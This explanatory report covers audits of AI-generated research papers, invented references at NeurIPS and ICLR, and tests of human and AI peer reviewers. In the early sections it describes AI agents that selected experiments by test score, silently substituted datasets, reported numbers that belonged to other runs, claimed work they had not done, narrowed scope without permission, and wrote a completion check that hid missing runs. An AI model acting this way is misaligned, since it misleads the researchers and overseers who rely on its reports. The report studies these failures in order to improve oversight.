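| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

This happens because the systems are designed to give the model test scores when it chooses between experiments. Lucky results are then more likely to reach the manuscript, much as they were with Jr. AI Scientist's search for a first success. The manuscript may show no sign of this, because the rejected experiments appear only in the logs.

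### A plausible score on the wrong data

For the leakage test, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of 20% or 30% of the examples without telling the systems. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80%, because its predictions won't match the wrong labels. A much higher score would suggest that the program had used the test labels.

Neither system seems to have done this, but both sometimes replaced the data. In one Agent Laboratory run, 30% of the labels were wrong, so the accuracy ceiling was 70%. The system reported 69% on validation data and 66% on test data. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to these numbers, which were slightly below the best previous result and showed only a small drop from validation to test. But the system had generated its own dataset instead of using the supplied one. It did this for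 faster training or prototyping, according to the log, and the paper did not mention the change. The 66% may be a correct measurement, but it isn't a result on the dataset the study was about.

Other substitutions produced suspicious results. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. The reviewers of a real paper would not know the ceiling, but they might wonder how a new method had raised the best accuracy from 80% to 100%. The preprint identifies such substitutions, or the use of only part of the data, in five of 20 AI Scientist-v2 runs and two of 20 Agent Laboratory runs.

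### How much the files helped the auditor

The auditor was a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the preprint). For each project, it received the task description, the manuscript and a set of rules for recognising one fault. In the second condition, it also received the code and logs. It then answered yes or no to whether the fault was present.

Half of the projects contained the fault in question, so an auditor that always answered "yes", always answered "no" or guessed at random would be right about 50% of the time. The final version of the study covers five faults. The researchers added the fifth, undisclosed changes to the dataset, after finding such changes in the leakage test.

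Accuracy counts missed faults and false alarms alike. The study also reports an F1 score, which both kinds of error lower, of 0.42 without the files and 0.81 with them. Accuracy and F1 together imply that the auditor's detection rate rose from roughly 34% to 79% with the files, while the share of clean projects it wrongly flagged fell from about 26% to 16%.

The preprint used an earlier set of projects and reported a smaller overall improvement, from 51.4% to 74.0%. But it reported results separately for four faults, which is useful because the faulty examples had different origins.

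| Fault | Origin of the faulty examples | Accuracy, manuscript only | Accuracy with code and logs | Clean projects wrongly accused, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | The systems' own behaviour | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Selection by test score | The systems' own behaviour | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Data leakage | Planted by the researchers | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | Planted by the researchers | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |

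Access to the code and logs raised accuracy by 15 to 17 percentage points for faults the systems had made themselves, and by 25 to 35 points for planted ones. To plant data leakage, Luo and colleagues changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the manuscript. If they left it unchanged, nobody could have found the fault from the manuscript alone, and accuracy without the files was bound to be near 50%. The overall gap of 28 points in the final version therefore probably overstates how much the files help with naturally occurring faults.

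The comparison also involves no human reviewers. An expert might detect more from a manuscript than Gemini did, particularly when the problem is the choice of benchmark. On the other hand, the auditor knew which fault to look for, unlike an ordinary reviewer.

### 135 papers on open problems

Newer models might not share the faults of these two systems. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent AI agents on unsolved research problems. The preprint, dated 13 October 2026, came from Carnegie Mellon University, several US national laboratories and other institutions. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of the national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and specified what a successful paper would have to establish. Each agent attempted all 15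 problems and submitted its code and logs along with the paper.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also one of the nine models tested, judged each submission four times. It applied about 18 integrity criteria per paper, including whether the paper's numbers matched the logs and whether the code carried out the method described. A paper had to meet all the criteria to pass, and 114 of the 135 papers failed.

| Model | Papers that met every integrity criterion | Papers that met at least 90% of them | Share of all criteria met |
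|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90.4% |
| Six other models | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 54.4% to 66.5% |

The six other models were Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. The large differences between models suggest that many of these faults are avoidable.

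In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these problems. Some mismatches were small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the judge's decisions, mentions one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repeat runs when the agent had completed nine. A single such error was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 papers that failed were not necessarily worthless.

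A model's pass rate also depends heavily on which model judges its papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers with the same instructions as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed six, and they disagreed about eight. Both judges found the fewest integrity problems in papers by OpenAI's models, so GPT-6 Astra's high score is probably not just a result of judging its own work.

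### Why the agents' own checks failed

The agents had plenty of opportunity to correct these problems, because they had no time limit and the researchers could restart each one up to five times to inspect and improve its work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for example by treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, the agent recognised a shortfall but did not fix it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

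Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its script for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, and that program took its list of experiments from the launching script rather than the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A reviewer who saw only the "41/41" would be reassured, and an auditor who did not compare it with the plan might be too.

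### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can misreport a number without inventing it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace a sample of numerical claims from 18 of the 135 papers to the agent's files. They found 53 claims without proper support. In 47 of them, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though the agent could have calculated some of them without saving them.

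One paper credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Fidelity measures how closely a quantum simulation matches the correct state. Another paper reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an error rate. A third reported a cost for a quantum circuit, and the only matching number was in a log line recording that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

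An auditor who has the files can still easily miss a misplaced number. One who only searched the files for each reported number would have accepted at least 87% of the unsupported claims, because the files contain so many numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when shown the most likely sources and their labels, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers.

### An AI reviewer that read the code

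AI reviewers can also use code to assess research by people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers could open any submitted code, which was available for 74% of the papers.

One of these papers described a faster way to simulate the movement of molecules. The method repeatedly solves an equation involving a matrix that records how much the molecular states in its training set overlap. If two states are nearly identical, the equation can become unsolvable. An AI reviewer found that the code passed this matrix to a standard solver without any safeguard, and reported that the line crashed on an artificial matrix with this problem. The reviewer had found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claim that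 the method was robust, but it had not shown that any published result was wrong, because it did not test a matrix from the paper's simulations.

The scientists rated 60.0% of the criticisms from one AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, and one recurring weakness was losing track of information spread over several files. Kim and colleagues did not test the same AI reviewers without the code, so it is unclear how much of this performance depended on it.

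### Should venues require the files?

Citing their results, Luo and colleagues repeat Shah's proposal that venues require the logs and code of AI-generated research and have language models examine them. The case for collecting the files is strong, because without them nobody could have discovered that Agent Laboratory's 66% came from a different dataset. It is less clear how much weight to give an automated audit.

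Time is a fairly small obstacle to auditing papers this way. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their 135 submissions, and the judge took 63 hours to grade them, or about 28 minutes each. At that rate, auditing the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 2,500 hours, which many computers could share. But a general audit would probably be less reliable, because Lee and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each problem, and the scientists made 112 corrections to the task descriptions and criteria.

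The files can also be very large. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a simple program to trace numbers to their sources, but could not run it on 16 of the 135 submissions because they exceeded 10 gigabytes. Another 15 took too long to process.

False positives are a more serious problem. If an auditor wrongly flags 16% of clean papers for any given fault, and checks every conference submission for five such faults, it will flag about 58% of clean papers for at least one (1 − 0.84⁵), assuming the errors are independent. An area chair could not reject papers on the basis of these flags alone, so someone would have to confirm each one, which is quicker when the auditor cites a specific file and line.

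Failing to find support for a number does not prove that the number is wrong either. People confirmed 78 of the 85 claims for which the tracing program had found a source, but they could also trace 80 of the 126 claims that the program had failed to confirm. Treating those failures as evidence of misconduct would have been wrong in most cases.

Adding AI to a human audit team may not help. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) examined how well teams assess the reproducibility of social science. The result in its title favours leaving the final judgement to people, although auditing thousands of papers would be impractical without automation.

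Submitted files may also be incomplete. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files or records. A common format would help. *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, a public collection of 558 records of AI agents working on scientific tasks, stores nine kinds of information for every step, including the agent's tool calls, errors and reasons for revising its approach. But authors could still leave out runs they would rather hide. A rule that applied only to papers declared as AI-generated would also give authors a reason not to declare them.

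Complete files help only if reviewers open them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers' incentives mathematically. In the model, reviewers check carefully only if the benefit to them exceeds the value of the time they would save by relying on superficial signs of quality. A large influx of papers that take little effort to produce makes careful checking less attractive. The paper proposes, among other things, having AI agents assemble the evidence and rewarding human volunteers for settling disputes and inspecting a random sample of papers that seemed unproblematic. The random sample is a good idea because it would also reveal faults that every AI auditor had missed. Nobody has yet tested the proposal at a conference.

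Even perfect files and auditors would not remove faults in a study's design. The AI agents described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* proposed hypotheses too simple to support any conclusion and relied on experiments run only once. In *Into the Unknown*, 21 papers passed the integrity check because the judge found their accounts of the work honest, but none met all the conditions the scientists had set for a successful study.

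## Invented references at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026

Searching for a cited work's title is usually enough to discover that it doesn't exist, and requires no code, logs or special expertise. Agents4Science used software to check references, but later scans of NeurIPS and ICLR papers found false references that several human reviewers had let through. These references were in the manuscript for anyone to look up, unlike Agent Laboratory's replaced dataset.

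Indirect evidence suggests that most of these papers are human research written with AI help, not the output of AI scientist systems. Both conferences require human authors, and NeurIPS mentions that the AI-text detector Pangram classed only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. The share is probably higher among papers with false references. The head of GPTZero, the company that ran the scans, estimates that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. But that estimate concerns the writing, and people who run their own experiments can still have a language model write them up.

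### Two scans by a company that sells the software

GPTZero is a Canadian company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, so it has a commercial interest in finding many of them. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues examined papers that reviewers had read but ICLR had not yet accepted or rejected. A few weeks later, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues examined papers already presented at the conference.

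| | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Under review | Accepted and presented |
| Papers scanned | 300 of about 19,500 submissions | 4,841 of 5,290 accepted papers |
| Papers with a confirmed false reference | 50 (16.7%) | 51 or 53 (1.1%) |
| False references published | 50, one per paper | 100 |
| Reviewers per paper | 3 to 5 | 3 or more |

GPTZero gives both 51 and 53 as the number of NeurIPS papers with invented references, and its list names 51. One of those papers contains 13 of the 100 references. The 100 are not a complete count, because GPTZero says it found hundreds.

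The two percentages aren't comparable. The NeurIPS papers had passed a review process that rejected three quarters of submissions, and GPTZero doesn't explain how it chose the 300 ICLR papers.

The ICLR scan is better evidence about reviewers because the papers were still under review. NeurIPS authors can change a paper after acceptance, so they may have added some of the false references after review. Neither scan shows how often reviewers catch false references. If a NeurIPS reviewer noticed an invented reference and the authors removed it, the paper would not be on GPTZero's list. Esau and colleagues say that "most" of the ICLR reviewers missed the false references, which implies that some noticed, but they give no numbers.

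Reviewers missed false references even in papers they rated poorly. The average ratings of the 50 ICLR papers had a median of 3 out of 10, so most were heading for rejection anyway. Only four papers averaged 6 or more, but two of those averaged 8 and would probably have been accepted.

### How people confirmed the false references

Like the software at Agents4Science, GPTZero's software flags any reference it can't find online. A staff member then checks the flagged references. At ICLR, the software flagged 90 papers, and staff confirmed a false reference in 50 of them.

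One NeurIPS paper cites "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe, supposedly published in an engineering journal in 2021. GPTZero's staff found no such title or authors, and no such article in the journal. The citation's web address and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) were also false.

One of the two ICLR papers rated 8 cites a real paper, "Segment everything everywhere all at once", but all ten listed authors are wrong. A reviewer who knew the paper might recognise the title and not check the authors.

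In a third case, the authors confirmed the mistake. Their NeurIPS paper cites a work on video annotation by Mehdi Azabou and others, with an identifier that leads to an unrelated preprint. After GPTZero published its list, they said something had gone wrong when they generated the reference, and that they had meant to cite "Mine your own view", a real paper whose first author is Azabou.

Some invented references could be spotted without a search. Another NeurIPS paper credits two works to "Firstname Lastname and Others", one with a note that the web address would follow. Anyone who read that reference list carefully would very likely have noticed them.

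### Invented, garbled or mistyped

An invented reference describes a work that nobody wrote. A garbled reference mixes details of a real work with false ones, such as the right title with the wrong authors. A typing mistake, such as "Deep leaning" for "Deep learning", still lets the reader find the work. GPTZero excludes typing mistakes and dead links, but counts garbled references whose errors look typical of a language model. For ICLR, it also excluded any reference whose title and authors clearly matched a real work, no matter how wrong the rest was.

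Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six seemed to be entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two had unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible title that matched no real work. Counting only the entirely invented references would reduce GPTZero's total by about a third. The reduction could be larger for the 50 ICLR examples, since GPTZero wrote "no match" in its notes for only 23 of them.

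However, nobody can reliably tell from a reference alone whether a language model made up the source or garbled a real one. Ansari presents the Azabou reference as an invention, but the authors' correction shows that it began as a real one.

Ansari may have misjudged the origin of another invented reference, to a work on depth estimation. The same reference appears in an earlier preprint, and Ansari suggests that a language model learned it from there and repeated it. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper are both called NFL-BA and have nearly the same subtitle. They are probably two versions of one project, so the authors may have copied their own reference list.

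### Do independent checks agree?

Researchers without a product to sell have found the same problem, though their counts differ. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and six other conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 references whose titles had no close match. A team of 16 spent about a month checking these by hand and found 603 references to works they could not trace and 136 with seriously wrong details. The rest were genuine or pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. One of the works they could not trace, an article on watermarking computer code, is cited in a NeurIPS 2025 paper and is not on GPTZero's list.

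Xu and colleagues report that an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase fits the spread of AI writing tools, but people and ordinary software cause such errors too. The most common error, a wrong title for a paper called AugMix, appears in 16 papers and probably comes from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference reviews.

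In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably false. By comparison, only 29 papers on GPTZero's list, about 0.6% of those scanned, have two or more.

Part of the gap must come from GPTZero publishing only some of its findings. The definitions also differ. Russinovich and colleagues count non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists, but ignore a wrong year or venue. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would not have flagged a real title with ten wrong authors.

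Counts of invented references can be far too high if nobody confirms them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 939 references in AI survey papers that an automated check had failed to verify. It attributed 78.5% of the failures to text extraction errors and 16.4% to broken links, and classed only 5.1% as references to works that don't exist. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented.

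ICLR's own check supports GPTZero's main finding. In its retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR says that many submissions cited documents that didn't exist or gave "egregiously incorrect" details. ICLR doesn't name the software it used, but GPTZero says ICLR has hired it to check submissions, so the two checks may not be fully independent. However, ICLR's organisers looked at every flagged reference themselves.

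The retrospective also suggests that 16.7% is too high for ICLR as a whole. At that rate, about 3,250 submissions would have been affected, but ICLR rejected only 779 for rule violations of any kind. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may have had false references. Even so, the gap probably means that GPTZero's 300 papers were not typical or that ICLR required stronger proof than GPTZero did.

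### Why reviewers didn't look

Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a reference of being fake. Among all respondents, 91.5% thought authors were primarily responsible for accurate references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with the scans. Reviewers may also notice a suspicious reference and not report it, since 44.4% said they would check it privately or ignore it.

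Checking 40 references at a minute each would take 40 minutes that a reviewer could spend on the experiments. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references, which is a weaker request than asking them to look up every one. It also barred them from sharing submissions with language models, which probably ruled out uploading the paper to an AI-based reference checker.

Conferences can do the first search themselves at little cost. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one large scan. At that price, checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost under $900, though people would still have to confirm the results.

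### What the conferences did

ICLR's 2026 policy, set before the scan, made authors responsible for anything a language model wrote and treated a substantial falsehood as a violation of the conference's code of ethics. In November 2025, ICLR said that invented references counted as such falsehoods and that it was already desk-rejecting papers for them (rejecting the papers without waiting for the usual decision).

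It then ran a reference check on the submissions. The software often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed false reference, but let authors appeal.

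NeurIPS had a similar rule but responded more cautiously. Its 2025 policy gives the use of unchecked references from a language model as an example of content that is "not scientifically sound", and allows NeurIPS to revoke a paper's publication for it. After the scan, the NeurIPS board told Fortune that working out the implications would take much more effort, and announced no retractions or corrections (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

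The ACL conference also found the problem after accepting papers, but it was stricter. During its final checks in 2026, it identified more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. ACL rejected them after senior organisers confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. It had the advantage of catching the papers before publication, whereas the NeurIPS papers were already public.

### Does a false reference invalidate the results?

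The NeurIPS board argues that even if 1.1% of papers have incorrect references because of language models, the content of those papers may still be valid. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. ICLR's rejections do not contradict this, because they are penalties for breaching authors' duties and do not depend on whether the experiments were sound.

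In the statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) counters that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results. She argues that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a false reference is false evidence, and excusing it encourages others to take the same risk. She also describes how this can happen by accident. Shortly before a deadline, a friend of hers asked a language model to fix the formatting of a correct reference list, and the model added a non-existent paper that listed the friend as a co-author.

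The board is right about the results of many papers. An invented survey cited in an introductory sentence doesn't change a measured accuracy. But if the missing work is supposed to contain a theorem used in a proof, or the score of a rival method, the paper's conclusion may depend on it. Someone has to check how the paper uses each reference, and the board's general statement is no substitute for that check. The blogger's argument supports strict rules better than it supports a claim about the experiments.

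Nobody seems to have tested whether papers with invented references also have more faults in their code or data. A lack of invented references certainly doesn't show that the rest of a paper is sound. Jr. AI Scientist's developers found no invented references in its three newer papers but did find invented experiments.

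## How many planted errors human and AI reviewers find

The scans of NeurIPS and ICLR papers could not show how often reviewers catch false references, because nobody knew how many the original submissions contained. Ordinary review has the same problem with every kind of fault, since nobody can tell how many a reviewer missed.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers plant known errors in a paper, give it to reviewers and count how many of the errors the reviews mention. People wrote nearly all the papers in these tests, so the results show how much reviewers miss in general, rather than in AI-generated papers specifically.

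The number of planted errors a reviewer is credited with finding depends on how strictly the judge compares the review with the list of errors. If the planted error is a wrong sample size and the reviewer writes only that the statistics need more detail, a strict judge would call this a miss, but a lenient one might call it a hit. In recent tests of AI reviewers, the judge is usually a language model.

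### Human reviewers

Nihar Shah and his colleagues ran a planted-error experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024, with the cooperation of its programme chairs. Shah describes the set-up in slides that Khuong and colleagues collected. The researchers wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with one major error in a claim presented as a key contribution. All the errors were in the main text, so reviewers could find them without reading the appendix. The conference's normal review process produced 79 reviews.

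Hardly any reviewers objected to a planted error described in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah. Fifty-four made no comment on the part with the error, 19 considered it sound, and one wrote "this looks really fishy".

These numbers add up to 74, which leaves five reviews unexplained. Makkuni links the numbers to the version with the most obvious error, but the whole experiment had 79 reviews, so the counts probably cover all three versions. Even if the other five reviewers all questioned the error, the detection rate would be only about 8% (6 of 79). The reviews contained at least three endorsements of a false claim for every objection to it.

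Shah warns that the result may not generalise, since it rests on three errors in one paper. Older experiments at medical journals, published by teams led by Baxt (1998), Godlee (1998) and Schroter (2004 and 2008), found higher detection rates. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by AI agents, reviewers in controlled trials caught roughly 25% to 33% of planted errors, and training made little difference. The difference from Shah's result may come more from the errors than from the reviewers, since some errors are much easier to spot than others.

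A conference paper usually has at least three reviewers. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of naming an error, there is a 66% chance that at least one will name it (1 − 0.7³). If each has an 8% chance, the combined chance is 22%. Reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult errors, so the true figures are probably lower.

### AI reviewers

GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, also read Shah's three versions. It found one error every time, found another only when the researchers directed it to the right section, and never found the third. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) also wrote a set of short papers with deliberate errors, and GPT-4 detected the errors in about half of them. Liu and Shah considered this comparable to the human rates in the medical trials, but short papers contain much less text to check, so the comparison probably overstates GPT-4's relative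 ability.

Four tests from 2026 used full-length papers and newer models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) altered psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) altered recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) altered papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large AI conference. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) altered articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

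| Altered papers | Planted errors | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate | Check for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in psychology | 100 | 30.0% | 71.0% | None |
| 15 in astrophysics | 177 | 1.1% | 70.6% | Complaints about unaltered copies |
| 15 in machine learning | 180 | 1.7% | 81.1% | Complaints about unaltered copies |
| AAAI 2025 papers | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | None reported |
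| 200 journal articles | 200 | 17.0% | 60.5% | Recommendations on unaltered articles |

The best AI reviewers in these tests did much better than the human reviewers in the medical trials, but none of the four tests gave its altered papers to human reviewers too. The researchers also chose how hard the errors were to find. Litvak's first set soon proved too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, largely by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. A rate of 71% therefore applies to one set of errors and isn't a general measure of the model's ability.

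The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models a one-sentence request for a referee report. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions, 978 lines long, raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. They also raised the rate of Claude Code, the programming agent that audited the Agents4Science papers, by 32 percentage points. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts to check calculations when it had the detailed instructions, but none when it had the one-sentence request and the same tools.

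Two reviewers specialised in this work did far worse. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, found only three of the 180 machine-learning errors. Its size may be the main reason, but the result shows that a model can learn to write conference reviews without learning to find faults. The organisers of Agents4Science took a similar risk when they tuned their AI reviewers to match ICLR scores.

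The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave FARS's papers an average of 5 out of 10, found 40.7% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. It reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, which may have put it at a disadvantage on longer papers.

### Which errors AI reviewers miss

Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each paper. Nearly every copy contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one more general error, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. For example, a subtle numerical error changed the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one made a set of percentages add up to more than 100.

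The table shows detection rates for three of the strongest systems, all given detailed instructions. Each cell gives the rate for astrophysics first, then machine learning. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, combines models from several companies with programs that check calculations and retrieve cited papers.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
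| Citations | 18.2% / 57.8% | 26.7% / 60.0% | 46.7% / 53.3% |
| Numbers | 79.5% / 91.1% | 91.1% / 86.7% | 80.0% / 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% / 91.1% | 71.4% / 71.1% | 73.8% / 77.8% |
| General | 72.7% / 84.4% | 55.6% / 75.6% | 82.2% / 84.4% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find. The references were real, but the altered text misreported what the cited work had found or done, so searching for the title would not have exposed the error. Skepthical had to download and read the cited papers to find these errors. Claude Code could have done the same but never did. In machine learning, the other two systems did about as well as Skepthical, probably because the models had been trained on more of that field's literature.

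GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields when given a shorter version of the instructions, so Skepthical's overall lead is less impressive than it looks.

The AI systems in Litvak's test together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the preregistration information (preregistration means filing a public plan before a study begins) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the favorable ones. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but the test included no human reviewers who could confirm it.

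Litvak concludes from the 93 that combining different systems is a good way to find more errors. Running the same model again found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. But the systems tended to miss the same errors. If the eleven configurations in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* similarly reports that a panel of nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth only about two independent votes.

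An AI reviewer can also find an error and then leave it out of the review. Biswas and colleagues' system examines a paper in five stages, each covering one aspect, and then compiles and revises a final review. The stage that assesses a paper's significance found 53.3% of the errors planted in that category, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%. In the other four categories, the final reviews mentioned at least as many errors as the specialised stages found. The full system found 76.4% of correctness errors and 75.5% of errors in how a method was evaluated.

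### How much of the criticism is wrong

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by criticizing everything, and in Litvak's test, systems that wrote more comments generally found more of the planted errors. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 errors. Together, the eleven configurations made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Some may well have been, because the original papers had their own weaknesses.

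Zubeldia and colleagues checked complaints about the unaltered copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. The highest rate among the leading systems was 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

These rates cover only definite claims, because a language model discarded complaints that were uncertain or open to interpretation before the check. An unfair remark that the experiments are unconvincing, for example, might not count. Language models also made most of the judgements. A person checked the detection results for only one paper and did not check the false positives.

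Hamroun had four models review each of 200 published articles, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. After Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the same models missed between 39.5% and 83.0% of the flaws. Hamroun concludes that the models are both too harsh on sound papers and too likely to miss real flaws.

The evidence that the models miss flaws is stronger than the evidence that they are too harsh. Articles published in leading journals can still have serious weaknesses, so a recommendation to revise one is not necessarily a false positive. But the models' recommendations varied widely. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. If a model never recommends anything milder, its recommendations can't help an editor tell flawed articles from sound ones.

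AI reviewers can also be too lenient. In tests reported in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), they failed to detect verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. When given the figures, they scored papers slightly higher and detected fewer errors. An AI reviewer's score is therefore a poor guide to whether it has noticed a particular fault.

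### Why a better-rated review need not find more faults

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about AI reviewers. The study covers 124 drafts with 134 human reviews, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote competing reviews. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

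King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews and ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also compared a sample, without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

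This is good evidence that the AI reviews were more appealing as feedback and contained fewer mistakes. It reveals little about how many faults either side missed, because the drafts were real and came with no list of known errors. The service had also asked its experts to give constructive advice throughout the paper and discouraged them from stopping at the first fatal flaw, which helps an author revise but is the wrong instruction for a test of fault-finding.

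An AI judge may also favour reviews written by AI. King and Worthington tried to address this by using models from different companies, rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and checking claims against the manuscripts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that models from different companies still make similar judgements. Li also points out that the former editors did not read the papers as closely as authors or dedicated reviewers would, so they could not properly judge the scientific depth of the reviews. Li does agree that AI is good at spotting errors.

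King and Worthington mention two other comparisons of AI and human reviews, which had mixed results. In a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

People who rate reviews are easily influenced by length. In another experiment described in Shah's slides, researchers lengthened reviews without adding useful information, for example by copying in the paper's abstract and restating the scores from the form. Other researchers gave the original reviews an average of 3.73 on a seven-point scale and the padded ones 4.29. They also gave the padded reviews higher marks for coverage. AI reviews are often long, so length could account for part of their advantage in ratings.

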